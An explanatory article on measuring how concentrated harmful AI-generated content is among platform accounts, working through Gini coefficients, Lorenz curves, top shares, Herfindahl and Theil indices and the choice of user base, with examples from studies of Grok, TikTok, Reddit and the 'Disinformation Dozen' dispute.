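# Measuring how concentrated harmful AI-generated content is among users

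## What does it mean for harmful AI content to be concentrated among a few users?

Harmful AI-generated content is material that someone has made with a generative AI system and that injures the people who see it or the people it depicts. Invented news reports are one example, and sexualised images of real people who never consented are another. One can ask how much of it there is. One can also ask how many accounts stand behind it, which is a different question and needs different data. Concentration means how unequally accounts divide a total between them. (An account is a login or handle, and one person may run several.)

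Two hypothetical social media platforms each have a million accounts and carry a million posts a month, of which 10,000 are harmful and AI-generated. On Platform A, ten accounts post 1,000 of these each. On Platform B, 10,000 accounts post one each. Moderators on Platform A could stop all the harmful posts by suspending ten accounts, at least until the owners opened new ones. On Platform B, ten suspensions would remove only ten posts, and there are no repeat offenders to watch for. Platform B would have to change something that affects every user, such as which images its AI tool can generate. The likely causes also differ. A thousand harmful posts a month from one account suggests automation and perhaps a profit motive, whereas one post each from 10,000 people suggests an easy tool and a passing fashion. Real cases fall between these extremes.

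### Prevalence and concentration

Content prevalence is the share of all content that is harmful, and user prevalence is the share of all users who contributed any of it. Platforms A and B have the same content prevalence, 1%, but their user prevalence differs by a factor of a thousand. Neither measure shows how the harmful content is divided among its contributors. If 10,000 contributors posted 50,000 harmful posts in total, each may have posted five, or one may have posted 40,001 and the rest one each.

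Content can be less common but more concentrated among users. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, ran AI detectors over posts about the 2024 US presidential election from the three months to the end of September. They classed about 1.4% of the texts and 12% of the images as AI-generated, harmful or not. Roughly 3% of the accounts that shared any AI text were responsible for 80% of it, while 10% of the accounts that shared AI images were responsible for 80% of those images. AI text was therefore much rarer than AI images but more concentrated. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026) cites a similar finding for fake news on Twitter, where 0.1% of accounts generated 80% of the fake news around one election, although fake news made up only about 6% of news consumption.

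People easily mistake a large amount of harmful content for a large number of harmful users. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,090 Americans across three studies what share of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment. The average guess was above 40%, but the true figure was 3.1% of active accounts over 18 months.

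In the same Reddit data, the 3.1% of accounts that posted at least one toxic comment wrote about a third of all comments on the site, toxic or otherwise. By definition, they wrote all of the toxic comments, so the one-third figure is not their share of the toxicity. These two percentages don't show how the toxic comments were divided among those accounts.

### Making, sharing, reach and asking

Concentration is always the concentration of some quantity, and for AI content at least four are worth keeping apart.

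Content can be concentrated among the users who make it. In *Agentic AI Accounts*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that use generative AI to automate most of their output. In one month these accounts uploaded 43,798 items, an average of about 124 each, and one posted 70 times in a single day.

Sharing is passing content on. It can be widespread when making is not, because a few people may produce what thousands of others repost.

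Reach is how often people see the content. The 354 TikTok accounts had drawn more than 4.5 billion views. Reach depends on followers and a platform's recommendation system as well as output, so the accounts that post most may not be the ones people see most. It can also be measured as the number of people who saw the content or as the content's share of everything they saw. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Social Media Misinformation*, posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election but made up only about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

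Asking means making a request to an AI system. Someone who asks for two hundred images and posts none of them will not appear in any count of posts.

Researchers sometimes combine how much content an account produces with how widely that content spreads. Chen and colleagues scored each account by the largest number *h* such that it had posted at least *h* AI-generated items with at least *h* retweets each. An account with a thousand AI images that nobody retweeted would score zero, even though it would rank near the top by number of images made. They called the top 1% of accounts "superspreaders", a term for accounts that contribute disproportionately to the spread of some type of content. The term has no fixed threshold.

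### Two settings, and how they merge

Concentration can be measured in two settings. The first is the spread of a type of content across a social platform. The user base, meaning all the accounts that could have contributed, is everyone on the platform. The unit is a post or a share, and outsiders can often collect the data because the posts are public. The second is the misuse of a deployed AI system, such as a chatbot or an image generator. The user base is everyone with access to the system, the unit is a request or a conversation, and usually only the company that runs the system has the logs.

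A measure of how concentrated harmful content is among a chatbot's users does not carry over to accounts on a social platform. Suppose someone has a private chatbot write 500 fake testimonials, then posts ten from each of 50 accounts. This person would appear as one very heavy user in the chatbot company's logs but as 50 different people on the social platform.

When a chatbot posts its output in public, generating content also publishes it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has been part of the social network X since December 2024. A user mentions it in a thread, and it answers in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains what this changes for non-consensual sexual imagery. Previously, the maker had to find a capable tool, typically a "nudifier" app or website, then obtain and upload a photograph of the target, generate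 the fake in private, and distribute it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, and there was a gap between making the image and publishing it. On X, the tool is built into the platform, the photograph is often already there, and the generated image is itself a public post.

Outsiders can observe public requests to Grok, which would normally sit in a company's logs. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations from February and March 2026 and examined some 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image. About 3% of these contained sexualised imagery of a real person that a user had explicitly requested. Because Grok's own account posts the images, a count by posting account would assign all of them to that one account. Concentration therefore has to be measured among the accounts that made the requests, and Fontana and colleagues found a good deal of it there.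 Their data do not cover private use of Grok, deleted conversations or later resharing, so they are useful for studying how people request and generate images in public but say little about how many people saw them.

### Why a few accounts usually dominate

Long before generative AI, observers of online communities had noticed that most members write little or nothing. Nielsen (2006) gave the best-known version of this observation, often called the 1% rule, in *The 90-9-1 Rule for Participation Inequality*. He wrote that in most communities 90% of users only read, 9% contribute a little, and 1% account for almost all the activity. He credited Will Hill with the first thorough study of the pattern, in the early 1990s.

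The 1% rule was a rule of thumb that few people tested for years. Van Mierlo (2014) tested it in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, using support forums for problem drinking, depression, panic disorder and smoking. Only 19% of the 63,990 registered members had ever posted. The most active 1% (641 people) wrote 74% of the posts, and the least active 90% wrote under 2%.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed: extreme values are common enough that a few accounts can determine the total. On these forums, the top 1% of members contributed most of the posts, whereas the tallest person in a group of a hundred contributes barely more than 1% of the group's combined height. This also makes averages misleading. The mean was nine posts per member, but four in five members had written none and the top 641 had written more than 660 each.

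The exact proportions vary. *Understanding the Engagement and Interaction of Superusers and Regular Users* reports that 60–70% of registered users never posted in two British communities for people with respiratory illness, well below Nielsen's 90%. A few users can dominate even when participation is even wider, as in a Facebook group for people coping with narcolepsy. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* reports that about 60% of the group's 774 members had taken part in the major discussions, but ten people had started 42% of the threads.

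If activity was this lopsided in these communities, where people were helping one another, then finding that a few accounts produce most of a platform's harmful AI content is weak evidence that harmful posting is unusual. It may only show that harmful posting resembles other posting.

### Reading "x% of users account for y% of the content"

Concentration findings mostly reach the public as a claim that x% of users produce y% of the content. To calculate x, researchers rank the accounts from most to least active and add up their contributions from the top until the sum reaches y% of the total. The number of accounts included in that sum, as a percentage of all accounts on the list, is x. The result depends on which accounts are on the list and what is counted in the total.

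The percentage of users who count as prolific depends on who is included in the total. Van Mierlo's 641 prolific members were 1% of registered members but 5% of those who had ever posted. If he had been able to count visitors who read without registering, the prolific members would have been less than 1%. Many studies of social media leave out silent users. In *Propagation from Deceptive News Sources*, Glenski, Weninger and Volkova (2018) used measures of income inequality from economics, including the Gini coefficient, which ranges from 0 for equal shares to 1 when one account holds everything. They applied these measures only to people who had shared at least once.

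The choice of base can reverse a comparison, or come close to reversing it. Chen and colleagues compared their 3% for AI text with the 0.1% for fake news and concluded that the sharing of AI content is less skewed. But their 3% is a share of the 170,980 accounts that had shared AI text, while they describe the 0.1% as a share of Twitter users. Three per cent of 170,980 is about 5,100 accounts, which is under 0.2% of the 3.1 million accounts in their text data. Most of the gap disappears on that wider base. The gap remains for images, where the top 10% of AI image sharers still make up about 2.3% of all accounts that posted an image.

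The total used to calculate concentration also matters, as a public dispute in 2021 shows. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American non-profit, announced that twelve people were responsible for almost two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content circulating on social media. CCDH's *The Disinformation Dozen* (2021) used a sample of content that users had posted or shared 812,000 times, and traced 65% of those posts and shares to the twelve. Their share was up to 73% on Facebook and up to 17% on Twitter. Facebook supplied about 85% of the sample, so the combined 65% mostly reflects Facebook.

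Facebook's head of content policy, Bickert (2021), replied in *How We’re Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders* that the twelve accounted for about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content on Facebook, less than a thousandth of CCDH's figure. She also objected that CCDH had analysed only 483 pieces of content from 30 groups. CCDH's chief executive, Ahmed (2021), pointed out in *Fact-Checking Facebook’s Latest Disinformation Campaign* that Facebook had divided by all vaccine content, true and false, and had ignored material that the twelve had created but ordinary users had posted.

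Both percentages could be correct, because they measure different things. CCDH calculated what percentage of posts and shares of anti-vaccine material originated with the twelve. Facebook's figure was a percentage of views of all vaccine content, and it credited the twelve mainly with what they had posted themselves. Bickert's complaint about the sample is the stronger part of her case, because Ahmed conceded that the groups were dedicated to vaccine misinformation. The 73% may well describe those groups, but it cannot support a claim about Facebook as a whole, still less about social media.

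Some large figures don't include the share of all content that a group of users produced. Stanusch and colleagues chose their 354 TikTok accounts because they mass-produce AI content. The accounts' billions of views show that such accounts can reach a large audience, but not what share of TikTok's AI content they supply. TikTok has reported 1.3 billion posts labelled as AI-generated. The accounts' 43,798 uploads in one month equal about 0.003% of that total, which built up over a longer period. Yet in an earlier sample of TikTok search results for neutral words such as "history", the organisation behind the study found that accounts of this type had posted over 80% of the AI imagery.

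Readers also can't tell from a concentration figure alone how strictly the researchers defined "harmful". The finding that 3.1% of Reddit accounts posted a severely toxic comment counts only comments that a classifier predicted nine in ten readers would find toxic. When Lee and colleagues lowered the cut-off to five in ten for the same comments, the share of accounts rose to 33.1%.

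## How do Lorenz curves, Gini coefficients and top shares work on counts of posts?

Once researchers have decided which accounts to include and what counts as harmful, they can list the number of harmful posts from each account. Economists have summarised similar lists, usually of incomes, for over a century. The same arithmetic works for posts, as an example with ten users shows.

Suppose ten users, Group X, made 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 10 and 30 harmful posts in a month. That is 50 posts, or an average of five each, although eight of the users made only one or two.

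### The Lorenz curve

The American economist Max Lorenz published his curve in 1905. For Group X, it plots the running percentage of posts against the running percentage of users, counted from the least active user to the most active. The six users with one post each are 60% of the group and made 12% of the posts. Adding the two users with two posts each brings the totals to 80% of users and 20% of posts. The ninth user brings them to 90% and 40%, and the tenth brings both to 100%.

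The Lorenz curve joins these points with straight lines, with users along the horizontal axis and posts up the vertical axis. It starts in the bottom left corner and stays close to the horizontal axis until the 80% mark, where it turns upwards. It then climbs from 40% to 100% over the last tenth of the users. If everyone had made five posts, the curve would have been a straight diagonal, known as the line of equality. The further the curve is below that line, the more unequal the group.

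Pellegrino (2024) points out in *The Gini coefficient*, a history of these measures, that Lorenz drew his own version with the axes the other way round. Lorenz tried it on Prussian incomes for 1892 and 1901. The two curves did not cross, and they showed that incomes were more concentrated in 1901.

### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient reduces the Lorenz curve to a single number. It is the area between the line of equality and the curve, divided by the whole area under the line of equality. On a graph whose sides have length 1, the area under the line of equality is 0.5 and the area under Group X's curve is 0.168. The area between them is 0.332, so Group X's Gini coefficient is 0.332 divided by 0.5, or 0.664.

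There is no need to draw anything, because a formula gives the same answer directly from the ordered counts:

G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × total) − (n + 1)/n

Here *n* is the number of users, x₁ is the smallest count and xₙ is the largest. The formula multiplies each count by its user's rank, so the tenth user contributes 10 × 30 = 300 to the sum and the first contributes 1 × 1 = 1. For Group X the sum is 441. Doubling it gives 882, dividing by 10 × 50 gives 1.764, and subtracting 1.1 leaves a Gini coefficient of 0.664.

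The coefficient also equals the average gap between the post counts of two randomly chosen users, divided by twice the mean count. Both users are drawn from all ten, so the same user can be drawn twice. The average gap here is 6.64 posts and twice the mean is 10, which again gives 0.664.

The Italian statistician Corrado Gini started from these gaps. *The origins of the Gini index* (Ceriani and Verme, 2012) traces the index to his 1912 book and counts thirteen formulations of it there. Pellegrino credits that book only with the average gap and dates the ratio to a 1914 paper. That paper supports Pellegrino, since Gini presents the ratio there as a new proposal. English readers had little access to it until Giorgi (2005) introduced an English version in *Reasons for a translation*.

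Gini's 1914 formula would give Group X a coefficient of 0.738 instead of 0.664, because it divides by *n* − 1 where the formula above divides by *n*. His coefficient therefore reaches exactly 1 when one person holds everything. In 1915 his collaborator Gaetano Pietra published the version now in common use. Pietra's version matches the area on the graph exactly, but its maximum is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.9 for ten users. The two versions differ by 0.1% for a thousand accounts, so the choice matters only for small groups, such as the few accounts that post some rare type of content.

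### Top shares, the Palma ratio and the Herfindahl index

A top share is the fraction of the total that the most active users produced. The top 10% of Group X is one user, who made 30 of the 50 posts, so the top 10% share is 60%. The top 20% share is 80%. The Lorenz curve shows both shares, because if the bottom 80% of users made 20% of the posts, the top 20% made the other 80%.

The Palma ratio divides the top 10%'s share by the bottom 40%'s share. In Group X, the top 10% made 60% of the posts and the bottom 40%, four users, made 8%, so the ratio is 60/8, or 7.5. Under perfect equality it would be 10/40, or 0.25.

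The ratio leaves out the middle half of the population because their share of income hardly varies. Cobham and Sumner (2013), in *Is It All About the Tails?*, credit the economist Gabriel Palma with noticing that the people between the poorest 40% and the richest 10% receive about half of national income in country after country. Nobody has shown that the middle half's share of posts is similarly stable, and in van Mierlo's health forums the middle half of members wrote almost nothing.

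The Palma ratio is undefined when the bottom 40% of users posted nothing, because it divides by their share of posts. This is common when the list includes users who never post. Most members of the forums van Mierlo studied never posted, so those forums have no Palma ratio.

Restricting the list to contributors avoids the division by zero, but the Palma ratio may still add little information. Often at least 40% of contributors posted exactly once. The bottom 40% then have one post each, so the ratio equals 2.5 times the mean number of posts times the top 10% share. For Group X that is 2.5 × 5 × 0.6 = 7.5. The ratio would therefore rise if the mean rose, even if the top 10% share stayed the same.

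The Herfindahl index, which economists use mainly to study competition between firms, is the sum of the squared shares. Group X's most active user has a share of 0.6, which squares to 0.36. The ninth user adds 0.04, and the other eight together add less than 0.006. The total is 0.41, and the most active user accounts for nearly nine-tenths of it.

Dividing 1 by the Herfindahl index gives the number of equally active users that would produce the same index. For Group X, that is about 2.5 users. This number is easier to interpret than the index, especially on a large platform. If 1,000 equally active users out of a million made 80% of the posts, the index would be about 0.0006, which looks negligible, but the equivalent number of equally active users would be about 1,560.

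### The Theil index and entropy

The Theil index is a related measure from information theory. Each user contributes their share of the posts multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of that share to an equal share. The index is the sum of these contributions, and users with no posts add zero. It runs from 0 for equality to the natural logarithm of the number of users, which is 2.30 for ten users. Group X scores 0.95.

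Entropy measures how evenly posts are spread across users. Normalised entropy divides it by its maximum, so 1 means perfect equality and 0 means that one user made every post. Higher values therefore mean less concentration, the opposite of the Gini coefficient. Group X has a normalised entropy of 0.59. For a fixed number of users, normalised entropy and the Theil index contain the same information.

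The advantage of the Theil index is that it splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. A researcher could use it to measure how much of the inequality in harmful posting is between countries and how much is between accounts in the same country. The Gini coefficient does not split as cleanly. But few readers will have a feel for how much inequality a Theil index of 0.95 represents. Cobham and Sumner quote the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that the formula is "not a measure that is exactly overflowing with intuitive sense".

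### Different groups with the same Gini

In another group of ten users, Group Y, six posted nothing and the other four made 8, 11, 13 and 18 posts. The total is again 50, and the Gini coefficient is again 0.664.

| Measure | Ten equal users | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Top 10% share | 10% | 60% | 36% |
| Top 20% share | 20% | 80% | 62% |
| Palma ratio | 0.25 | 7.5 | undefined |
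| Herfindahl index | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Equivalent number of equal users | 10 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Theil index | 0 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Suspending one user in Group X would remove most of the harmful posts, whereas in Group Y it would leave nearly two-thirds of them. The Gini coefficient does not distinguish the groups. The Theil index and normalised entropy barely distinguish them, and show Group Y as very slightly more unequal, because its six silent users raise these measures about as much as Group X's one dominant user does. Only the top shares and the Herfindahl index clearly identify Group X as the group with a dominant user.

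This can happen with large numbers too. *Problems with measuring inequality* (Economics from the Top Down, 2019) describes two model societies with the same Gini coefficient. Most of the inequality is at the bottom in the first society and at the top in the second. The top 1% received 7.5% of all income in the first and over 31% in the second.

*On the limitations of some current usages of the Gini Index* (Osberg, 2016) makes the point with an even simpler model of two classes, rich and poor. If everyone within a class is equal, the Gini coefficient is the top class's share of the total minus its share of the population. For posts, the Gini is 0.60 both when 1% of users make 61% of them and when 39% of users make 99%. A headline about "a tiny minority" would be accurate only in the first case.

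### When Lorenz curves cross

The Lorenz curves of Groups X and Y cross. The least active 60% of users account for 12% of posts in Group X and none in Group Y, so Group X's curve is higher there. The curves meet at 70% of users and 16% of posts, and Group Y's curve is higher after that. Group Y is more unequal at the bottom of the ranking, and Group X is more unequal at the top. The Gini coefficients match because the two areas between the curves happen to be the same size.

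If one Lorenz curve lies below another along its whole length, the lower curve represents the more unequal distribution, and the Gini coefficient, the Herfindahl index and the Theil index will all give the same ranking. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on the measure. According to Pellegrino, Lorenz's 1905 article includes an invented example of ten incomes in which the curves cross. Gini listed such crossings as a drawback of Lorenz's graph and thought that his own ratio removed it.

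The Gini coefficient always gives a result, but the result depends on how much weight the formula puts on each part of the distribution. Cobham and Sumner retell an example from the economist Anthony Atkinson, who compared the United Kingdom with West Germany. The poorer half of the population had a larger share of income in West Germany, yet the Gini coefficient ranked the United Kingdom as more equal. Atkinson objected that people present such measures as purely scientific when they contain a judgement about which inequalities matter.

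That judgement is a moral one for incomes but mostly a practical one for harmful posts. A moderator who wants to know if suspending a few accounts would help cares little whether an account posted once or not at all, so a measure that puts a lot of weight on the bottom of the ranking is a poor fit.

### What each measure is sensitive to

Cobham and Sumner repeat a common complaint that the Gini coefficient responds too much to changes in the middle of the distribution and too little to changes at the ends. The statistician Gastwirth disputes this in *Is the Gini index of inequality overly sensitive to changes*. He calculates how much the Gini coefficient falls when one person gives a small amount to someone lower in the ranking and nobody changes places. The fall depends on the size of the gift and the number of ranks between the two people, but not on where they are in the ranking. A gift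 of a given size therefore has the largest effect when it goes from the very top to the very bottom.

In Group X, for example, moving one post from the tenth user to the sixth crosses four ranks and lowers the Gini coefficient by 0.016, while moving one from the tenth to the ninth crosses one rank and lowers it by 0.004. The 20-post gap between the ninth and tenth users does not affect the size of either drop.

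Gastwirth's algebra is correct, but the complaint has some merit if one compares people whose incomes differ by a fixed amount rather than by a fixed number of ranks. Two households whose incomes differ by $1,000 have many others between them in the middle of the income distribution and hardly any at the top, so a small transfer between them changes the Gini coefficient more in the middle.

Counts of posts are crowded at the bottom instead, because most contributors have only one or two posts each. If 15,000 of 100,000 contributors posted exactly twice, moving one post from someone with three to someone with one crosses all 15,000 in the ranking. That changes the Gini coefficient about 15,000 times as much as moving one post from the most active account to the second most active. On such a list, the Gini coefficient is sensitive mainly to small differences among people who hardly post.

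Larger changes at the top affect the Gini coefficient more, though still not by much. If Group X's two most active users had made 20 posts each instead of 10 and 30, the top 10% share would drop from 60% to 40% and the Herfindahl index from 0.41 to 0.33. The Gini coefficient would drop only from 0.664 to 0.624.

A top share doesn't change when posts move between users on the same side of its cut-off. In this example, the top 20% share stays at 80% because both users belong to the top 20%. Similarly, the Palma ratio doesn't change when transfers stay within the middle half of the ranking. *Some Considerations Relating to the Measurement and Mitigation of Inequality* (2025) contrasts measures based only on the tails with "across the board" indices such as the Gini coefficient, which falls whenever someone gives to a person lower down and both keep their places. That is a good reason to prefer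 the Gini coefficient for describing inequality in general, but it matters less when the question is about a few accounts at the top.

### The 80:20 rule and the Pareto distribution

People often describe concentration with the 80:20 rule, in which 20% of users account for 80% of the total. The rule fixes only one point on the Lorenz curve, so many Gini coefficients are compatible with it.

The lowest Gini coefficient that fits the 80:20 rule is 0.60. A Lorenz curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points, because users are ranked from fewest posts to most. The most equal curve that fits the rule therefore runs straight from the bottom left corner to the point where 80% of users have made 20% of the posts, then straight to the top right corner. This is the two-class case again, with a Gini coefficient of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Any inequality within either class raises the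 coefficient, up to a maximum of 0.84 when one account makes 60% of the posts, 60% of accounts make none, and the remaining accounts make equal numbers. Group X, which also has an 80:20 split, has a coefficient of 0.664.

An 80:20 split requires a Gini coefficient of at least 0.60, but a coefficient above 0.60 doesn't establish that the split exists. Group Y has a coefficient of 0.664, yet its top 20% made only 62% of the posts.

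The same reasoning gives a minimum Gini coefficient for any published top share. In van Mierlo's forums the top 10% of members wrote more than 98% of the posts, so the coefficient must have been at least 0.88. The top 1% wrote 74%, which raises the minimum to about 0.94. These are minimums because the calculation assumes that everyone within a group wrote the same number of posts. In the 1914 paper that Giorgi republished, Gini shows how much grouping can lower the coefficient, using his colleague Pietra's calculations for landholdings in the Australian state of Victoria. The coefficient was 69.0% with 30 size classes, 67.8% with ten and 58.1% with four.

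A more exact figure requires an assumption about the shape of the whole distribution. The usual choice is the Pareto distribution, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, in which the proportion of accounts with more than *x* posts is proportional to 1/xᵃ. The number *a* is the tail exponent. When *a* is 2, accounts with over 1,000 posts are a hundred times rarer than accounts with over 100. When *a* is 1.16, they are only about 14 times rarer. A smaller exponent thus means a heavier tail. For any *a* greater than 1, the Gini coefficient is:

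G = 1/(2*a* − 1)

Gini gave this result in 1914 as 1/(2*h* − 3), where his *h* equals *a* + 1. The exponent also determines the top shares, since the most active fraction *u* of accounts produces a share of posts equal to *u* raised to the power 1 − 1/*a*.

| Tail exponent *a* | Gini coefficient | Top 20% share | Top 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 45% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 58% | 22% |
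| 1.16 | 0.76 | 80% | 53% |
| 1.1 | 0.83 | 86% | 66% |

An exact Pareto distribution with an 80:20 split therefore has an exponent of about 1.16 and a Gini coefficient of about 0.76. The lowest Gini coefficient possible for a distribution of any shape with an 80:20 split is 0.60. Glenski and colleagues, who applied these measures to retweets of news sources, mistakenly describe 0.60 as the minimum for "a Pareto 80:20 distribution".

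In a Pareto distribution, *a* determines the Gini coefficient and all the top shares, so each can be calculated from any other. Post counts cannot follow a Pareto distribution exactly, because they are whole numbers and many accounts are tied at one post, and the fit may be poor in other ways. Reporting both the Gini coefficient and top shares can therefore add information.

Dropping the smallest cases from a Pareto distribution leaves its Gini coefficient unchanged, so researchers can check whether data follow one by dropping those cases and recalculating the coefficient. In the 1914 paper, Gini reports this test on Danish figures for 1909. The coefficient for incomes fell from 45.6% to 41.3% without the lowest 63% of cases, then stayed close to 40% as more were dropped, so a Pareto distribution described all but the smallest incomes fairly well. The coefficient for wealth fell from 92.7%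 to 64.8% without the lowest 78%, and kept falling to 52.0%. Calculating the top shares of Danish wealth from its Gini coefficient by assuming a Pareto distribution would therefore have given wrong answers. Researchers can run the same check on post counts, although estimating the exponent of a heavy tail from a sample is difficult.

### Measures for finding a dominant few

A top share is the most direct measure of whether a few accounts produce most of the harmful content, but it should be reported with the number of accounts it covers. On the hypothetical Platform A from earlier, ten accounts made 1,000 harmful posts each, while on Platform B, 10,000 accounts made one each. Among contributors, both platforms have a Gini coefficient of 0 and a top 10% share of 10%, because all the contributors on a given platform posted equally often. However, the top 10% of contributors is one account on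 Platform A and 1,000 accounts on Platform B. The Herfindahl index also distinguishes the platforms, corresponding to ten equal accounts on Platform A and 10,000 on Platform B.

The Gini coefficient is still worth reporting because it uses every account on the list, doesn't depend on a cut-off that somebody may have picked for effect, and allows comparison with studies that report nothing else. But it cannot show whether the inequality comes from a few very active accounts or many nearly inactive ones, so it should always be reported with a top share.

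Several top shares are better than one, because a single share can miss how posts are distributed above and below its cut-off. Some economists now leave out the summary index. According to Quartz's *The main metric economists use to measure inequality is deeply flawed*, the World Inequality Database prefers to compare the income shares of groups such as the top 1%, the top 10%, the middle 40% and the bottom 50%. For harmful posts, the cut-offs would have to be finer at the top, perhaps 0.1%, 1% and 10%, because the top 1% of a million accounts is still 10,000 accounts.

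## Which users, accounts and content should be counted?

Anyone calculating a Gini coefficient or a top share has to decide whether to include accounts that posted nothing harmful. That decision can affect the result more than the behavior of the accounts that did.

### Adding silent users

The ten users in Group X made 50 harmful posts between them, and their Gini coefficient is 0.664. If another 90 people used the same platform that month and posted nothing harmful, counting them too would raise the coefficient to about 0.97, even though the ten users' behavior is the same.

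The Lorenz curve makes the reason visible. Silent users come first in the ranking, so the curve runs flat along the horizontal axis until it reaches the contributors. Their part of the curve keeps its height but has to fit into a narrower strip on the right. If *p* is the share of users who contributed at all (the user prevalence), the strip has width *p*, and the area under the curve shrinks to *p* times what it was. The Gini coefficient equals 1 minus twice that area, so:

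G(all) = 1 − *p* × (1 − G(contributors))

For Group X with its 90 silent neighbours, *p* is 0.1, and 1 − 0.1 × 0.336 gives 0.966.

The formula also explains why Groups X and Y have the same coefficient. Only four of Group Y's ten users posted, and they posted similar amounts, so the Gini coefficient among those four is just 0.16. Including the six users who posted nothing raises it to 1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.664.

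When few users contribute, G(all) is close to 1 however evenly or unevenly activity is spread among them, so it mostly reflects the user prevalence. It cannot fall below 1 − *p*, its value when all contributors are equally active. On the hypothetical Platform B, where 10,000 of a million accounts made one harmful post each, the coefficient is 0 among contributors but 0.99 for the whole platform. In the Reddit data, where 3.1% of active accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, the coefficient for all active accounts must be at least 0.969.

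G(all), the Gini coefficient across all users, can fall even as misuse becomes more concentrated among the users responsible for it. Suppose 1% of users misuse an image generator in January, with a Gini coefficient of 0.5 among them. If 5% misuse it by June, with a coefficient of 0.8 among them, G(all) falls slightly, from 0.995 to 0.99.

Rounding makes it unreliable to run the formula backwards and recover the contributors' coefficient from a published figure for all users. If 2% of users contributed and a study reports G(all) as 0.99, the contributors' coefficient could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. It is much safer for researchers to publish G(contributors) and *p* separately, since readers can then work out G(all) for any user base.

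Adding the 90 silent users also raises Group X's top 10% share from 60% to 100%, because the top 10% now includes all ten contributors. The Herfindahl index stays at 0.41 because a silent user's share is zero, which adds nothing to the sum of squared shares. Reporting that one account made 30 of the 50 posts also remains accurate.

### Contributors, feature users or everyone

Even when silent users are left out, there are usually at least three defensible lists of users to count. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 50,000 used its image generator last month and 1,000 used it to make harmful images. Of those 1,000 accounts, the 100 most active made half of the harmful images, and the Gini coefficient among the 1,000 is 0.60.

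| Accounts on the list | Number of accounts | Gini coefficient | The 100 most active accounts as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 1,000 | 0.60 | 10% |
| Users of the image generator | 50,000 | 0.992 | 0.2% |
| All accounts | 1,000,000 | 0.9996 | 0.01% |

A headline writer could truthfully report that half the images came from 10% of users, 0.2% of users or 0.01% of users.

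Counting only the users who produced harmful content is the right way to test whether repeat offenders are responsible for most of it. Anyone planning enforcement needs to know this, because these are the only users who can be suspended for producing it. This method does not show how unusual the behaviour is among all users.

Counting everyone who used the generator suits questions about the tool itself, such as how many of its users misuse it and how many others a restriction would inconvenience (here 49,000). It is also the fairest basis for comparing two tools, because a generator that few people have tried will have few misusers on any platform, even if a large share of those people misuse it. In the public Grok data, the equivalent group is the accounts that asked Grok for an image.

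Counting the whole user base shows how rare it is for an account on the platform to make this material. That is relevant to measures that would affect everyone, such as identity checks at sign-up, and to public beliefs about how many users are to blame. But the whole user base is a poor basis for measuring concentration, as the formula shows. Its size also depends on how many dormant and automated accounts the platform includes, which outsiders can rarely check.

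Reports on concentration should give the contributors' figures first, with the user prevalence beside them. However, the contributors' figures depend heavily on how many people contributed only once. If 40 silent users join Group X's list, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.93. If those 40 people make one harmful post each, it falls to 0.43, even though the most active user has made 30 posts in both cases. Lengthening the study period has a similar effect to adding these single posts, because it gives more people time to contribute once. Two studies are therefore comparable only if they cover similar lengths of time and use the same minimum for counting someone as a contributor.

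### Which content goes into the total

The total used to calculate a share needs as much care as the list of accounts. CCDH and Facebook counted differently at nearly every step in their dispute over the "Disinformation Dozen", so CCDH put the twelve anti-vaccine campaigners' share at 73%, while Facebook put it at 0.05% of views.

CCDH's researchers checked each item in their sample by hand. Ahmed says an item counted towards the twelve if it contained one of them or came from a website that one of them controlled or was connected with. CCDH then used CrowdTangle, Facebook's analytics tool, to find how often people had posted or shared those items anywhere on Facebook. An ordinary user who shared a campaigner's article therefore added to that campaigner's total.

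Facebook counted links associated with the twelve as well as their own posts. Ahmed objected that this still missed copies, because dozens of blogs in several languages had reposted articles by Joseph Mercola, one of the twelve. Timing may also have contributed to the gap between Facebook's figure and CCDH's. By the time Bickert published the 0.05% figure, Facebook had removed some of the twelve's pages and accounts and reduced the visibility of others, and she gave no dates for the views. CCDH's sample came from February and March 2021, several months earlier.

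Independent data from Twitter show how much of such a gap can come from the choice of total alone. In *One year of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on Twitter*, Pierri, DeVerna and colleagues (2022) collected 294 million English-language tweets about the vaccines and flagged those that linked to any of 1,718 websites with very poor reliability ratings. The most popular of these sites belonged to Children's Health Defense, the organisation led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., another of the twelve. Tweets linking to it made up about 18% of the tweets that linked to low-credibility sites, but about 0.30% of all tweets about the vaccines. Both percentages count the same tweets, but the first is about sixty times the second because it is a share of a smaller total.

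| Figure | Share of what | What counted towards it |
|---|---|---|
| CCDH, 73% | Posts and shares of anti-vaccine items found in 30 Facebook groups | Items featuring the twelve or from their websites, whoever posted them |
| CCDH, 17% | 120,000 anti-vaccine tweets and shares | Tweets featuring the twelve |
| Facebook, 0.05% | Views of all vaccine content, true or false | The twelve's own posts, and links associated with them |
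| Pierri and colleagues, 18% | Tweets linking to low-credibility sites | Links to Children's Health Defense |
| Pierri and colleagues, 0.30% | All vaccine tweets | Links to Children's Health Defense |

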